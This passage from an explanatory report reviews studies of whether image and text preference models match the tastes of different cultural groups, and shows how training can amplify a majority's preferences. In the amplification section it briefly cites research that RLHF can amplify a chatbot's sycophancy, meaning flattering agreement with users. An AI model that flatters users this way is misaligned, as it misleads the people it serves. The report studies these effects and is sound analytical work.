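A model trained on other people's ratings beat chance about as consistently as one trained on the viewer's own ratings for *Home*, but much less consistently for *Loving Vincent*. Because the features still predicted each viewer's own ratings of *Loving Vincent* fairly well, this result fits the team's explanation that people differ more over artistic images. In the middle row, the model had already learned from other people's ratings of the same scenes, so only the last row tests it on both new people and new material.

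Three of the features in the last row's study measured how the parts of a frame fit together. They improved predictions within each film but worsened them for the other film, because their relationship with beauty had reversed. A cue learned from one group of raters could fail in the same way for another group, but the study did not compare cultures, and the team did not record the viewers' ethnicity or community of descent.

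### Coral reefs and near-universal agreement

Alisa, Razak and colleagues (2025) surveyed a far more international sample for *Benthic communities on restored coral reefs confer equivalent aesthetic value*. They photographed healthy, restored and degraded reefs in Indonesia and asked each online respondent to choose the more beautiful photograph in each of 30 pairs. The 3,348 respondents came from 107 countries, led by France (28.5%), Indonesia (16.2%) and the United Kingdom (14%). They were not typical of those countries' populations, since 57% had a master's degree or doctorate and 53% were divers.

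The team found no significant effect of age, gender, nationality, education or familiarity with reefs, and concluded that agreement was almost universal. They then turned the choices into a score for each of 300 photographs and trained a neural network on 210 of them. Its predictions explained 95% of the variation in the scores of 45 held-out photographs.

The evidence for universal agreement is weaker than it seems. The statistical model tested whether a respondent's background changed their overall chance of choosing a photograph. But each choice was between two photographs, so people from every country chose half of the photographs they saw, whatever their taste. A difference in taste would show up in the choice of particular photographs, for example if Indonesians chose some of them more often than the French did, and the model had no term for that.

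The 95% is impressive, but it applies to new photographs rather than new people. If everyone finished the survey, each photograph appeared in about 650 comparisons, so the scores were very reliable and a model could in principle predict them closely. The task was also fairly easy, because the photographs ranged from colorful coral to gray rubble.

The team could still use the survey for a much better test by training the network on everyone else's choices and testing it on the scores from Indonesian respondents, both for all the photographs and for healthy reefs alone. About 540 respondents were from Indonesia, enough for each photograph to appear in roughly 108 of their comparisons. The test would still leave out most Indonesians, because the survey was only in English and French.

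### Street photographs and an older model

Quintana and colleagues compared an existing model's scores with the judgments of new raters. The model was trained on data from Place Pulse 2.0, an online project in which people from 162 countries compared more than 110,000 street photographs from 56 cities. The team used it to score the 400 photographs that the new raters, 1,000 participants in five countries, had compared.

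The model's median scores were 15–70% higher than the participants' on the four positive questions (safe, lively, wealthy and beautiful) and up to 32% lower on the negative ones (boring and depressing). The gap also varied by city. The model's median safety score for Santiago was only 3% too high, but its median liveliness scores were 45–84% too high in every city. Quintana and colleagues conclude that a single global model can give distorted results and advise researchers to retrain such models on local ratings.

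The gaps don't prove that the model misjudges these people's taste, though local ratings are still a sensible precaution. The participants compared the 400 photographs only with one another, so their median score had to be near the middle of the scale. The model scored the same photographs on a scale based on all of Place Pulse. The team had selected clear, daytime pictures, mostly from city centers. If these streets are more attractive than the average Place Pulse street, even a perfect model would give them higher scores than the participants did for positive qualities and lower scores for negative ones.

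A change of scale wouldn't affect the order of the photographs, so the picture-by-picture correlation suggested earlier for comparing countries would also be a fairer test of the model.

### Image-generation models in ten countries

Developers of image generators use preference models much as chatbot developers use reward models. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues tested several preference models in *CulturalFrames* (2025), using AI-generated pictures of everyday life in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. Three people from the country shown rated each of 3,637 pictures. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with their overall ratings, compared with 0.42 between the raters themselves.

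If 0.42 is the correlation between two individual raters, a perfect model would correlate at about 0.65 with one rater and 0.83 with the average of three. The scoring models were therefore further from the best possible result than a comparison of 0.31 with 0.42 suggests.

Some of what preference models learn carries over to new countries. UnifiedReward, trained on general human preferences with no special focus on culture, had a correlation of 0.28 with the overall ratings, compared with 0.14 for the model it was built from. HPSv2, another preference model, did relatively poorly, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that its training data had too narrow a range of raters and prompts. The question raters were asked may also have mattered, because these raters' overall scores depended more on whether a picture matched the prompt than on its quality, while HPSv2's training data may have emphasized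 quality.

The study also can't separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the pictures, because people rated only scenes from their own country. If a model predicts Iranian ratings poorly, Iranian homes may look unlike those in its training data, or Iranian raters may have different taste. To tell these apart, people in several countries would have to rate the same pictures.

Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, used these ratings to train a preference model. Its choice matched the raters' preference 83.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, a widely used preference model. But they split the data by picture pair without holding out a country, so the result doesn't show that the model would work in an eleventh country. They also removed the closest 9% of pairs, and they acknowledge that the other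 models had not been adapted to the remaining pairs.

Some scoring models are trained on ratings from a much narrower group of people. Developers used one of them, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, to select training pictures for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that its ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. When they ran it on the collection of New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, 21% of the European paintings scored 6 or higher, but none of the 6,191 works from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas did. Almost no European sculpture or decorative art scored that high either, so a preference for flat pictures explains part of the gap. Nobody rated the museum's works for the audit, so it can't show which groups of people would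 disagree with the scores.

### How training can widen a small difference

The models discussed so far only scored existing items. Training an AI system to raise the score can turn a small gap in reward into a large gap in behavior, as in the earlier 60–40 example. It can amplify a small difference between groups in the same way. Suppose group A supplies 80% of the raters and prefers formal replies to informal ones by 55% to 45%, while group B supplies the rest and prefers informal replies by 60% to 40%. Formal replies then win 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 40 = 52% of the pooled choices, so their reward is only 0.08 higher than that of informal replies.

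If the original system wrote both styles equally often, the ideal result again depends on β, which is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker:

| β | Share of formal replies after training |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 50 | 98% |

Group B now almost never gets the style that most of its members prefer, even though nobody's taste has changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly argues that training can amplify a chatbot's tendency to agree with users only if the reward already favors agreement, which can happen when raters prefer agreeable answers. *PAFO* (2026) adds that a reward model trained on everyone's choices tends to learn the majority's preferences.

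Image generators provide the most direct evidence of amplification. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces a bias toward attractive faces from human raters to generated images. The researchers told 47 people that a set of faces was AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher, even when asked about image quality. The researchers then edited photographs to change one facial trait at a time. In four of five preference models, attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any of the other 39 traits. Generators tuned to such preferences produced younger and more feminine faces, and sometimes produced attractive faces when the prompt asked for unattractive ones.

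Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, adjusted the random starting point of generated pictures to raise their scores from preference models. The prompts did not mention race. With two of the models, software classified more than 80% of the pictures that had originally shown Black people as showing White people after the adjustment.

Tests on generated faces can also exaggerate a bias. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made lighter and darker versions of the same faces and repeatedly picked the highest-scoring of four. Picking with the LAION predictor shifted generated faces toward darker skin by 26 degrees on a standard skin-tone scale but shifted real photographs by only 0.2 degrees, which could be chance. Xu varied only skin lightness, so this doesn't contradict Abdel Magid and colleagues' result, which involved changes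 in the whole face.

These experiments concern the people in the pictures, not differences between groups of raters. There is little direct evidence that training widens the gap between two groups' satisfaction. The closest test is Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X, but all its participants had been in the original rater pool.

### Rating the outputs again

A trained system may write answers unlike any its raters saw, so a reward model's accuracy on old comparisons is not enough to show whether people outside the rater pool will prefer the system's answers. The developer should give the same new prompts to the system before and after training, then have fresh raters from each group choose between the answers without knowing which is which. Some of these groups should have contributed no ratings to the training data.

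Each group needs enough people for its preference to be estimated separately. Estimating that preference to within about 5 percentage points takes roughly 384 independent choices. If each person makes 20 choices and those choices correlate at 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 1,114 choices from 56 people. Recruiting 20 people and asking each for 56 choices would cost about as much but give a less precise estimate.

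Suppose group A chooses the trained system 62% of the time and group B only 45%. With the original 80–20 mix, the pooled figure is 58.6%, which looks like a clear improvement. But group B's result suggests that training made the answers worse for that group. The developer can check whether the reward model had also scored poorly against group B's ceiling.
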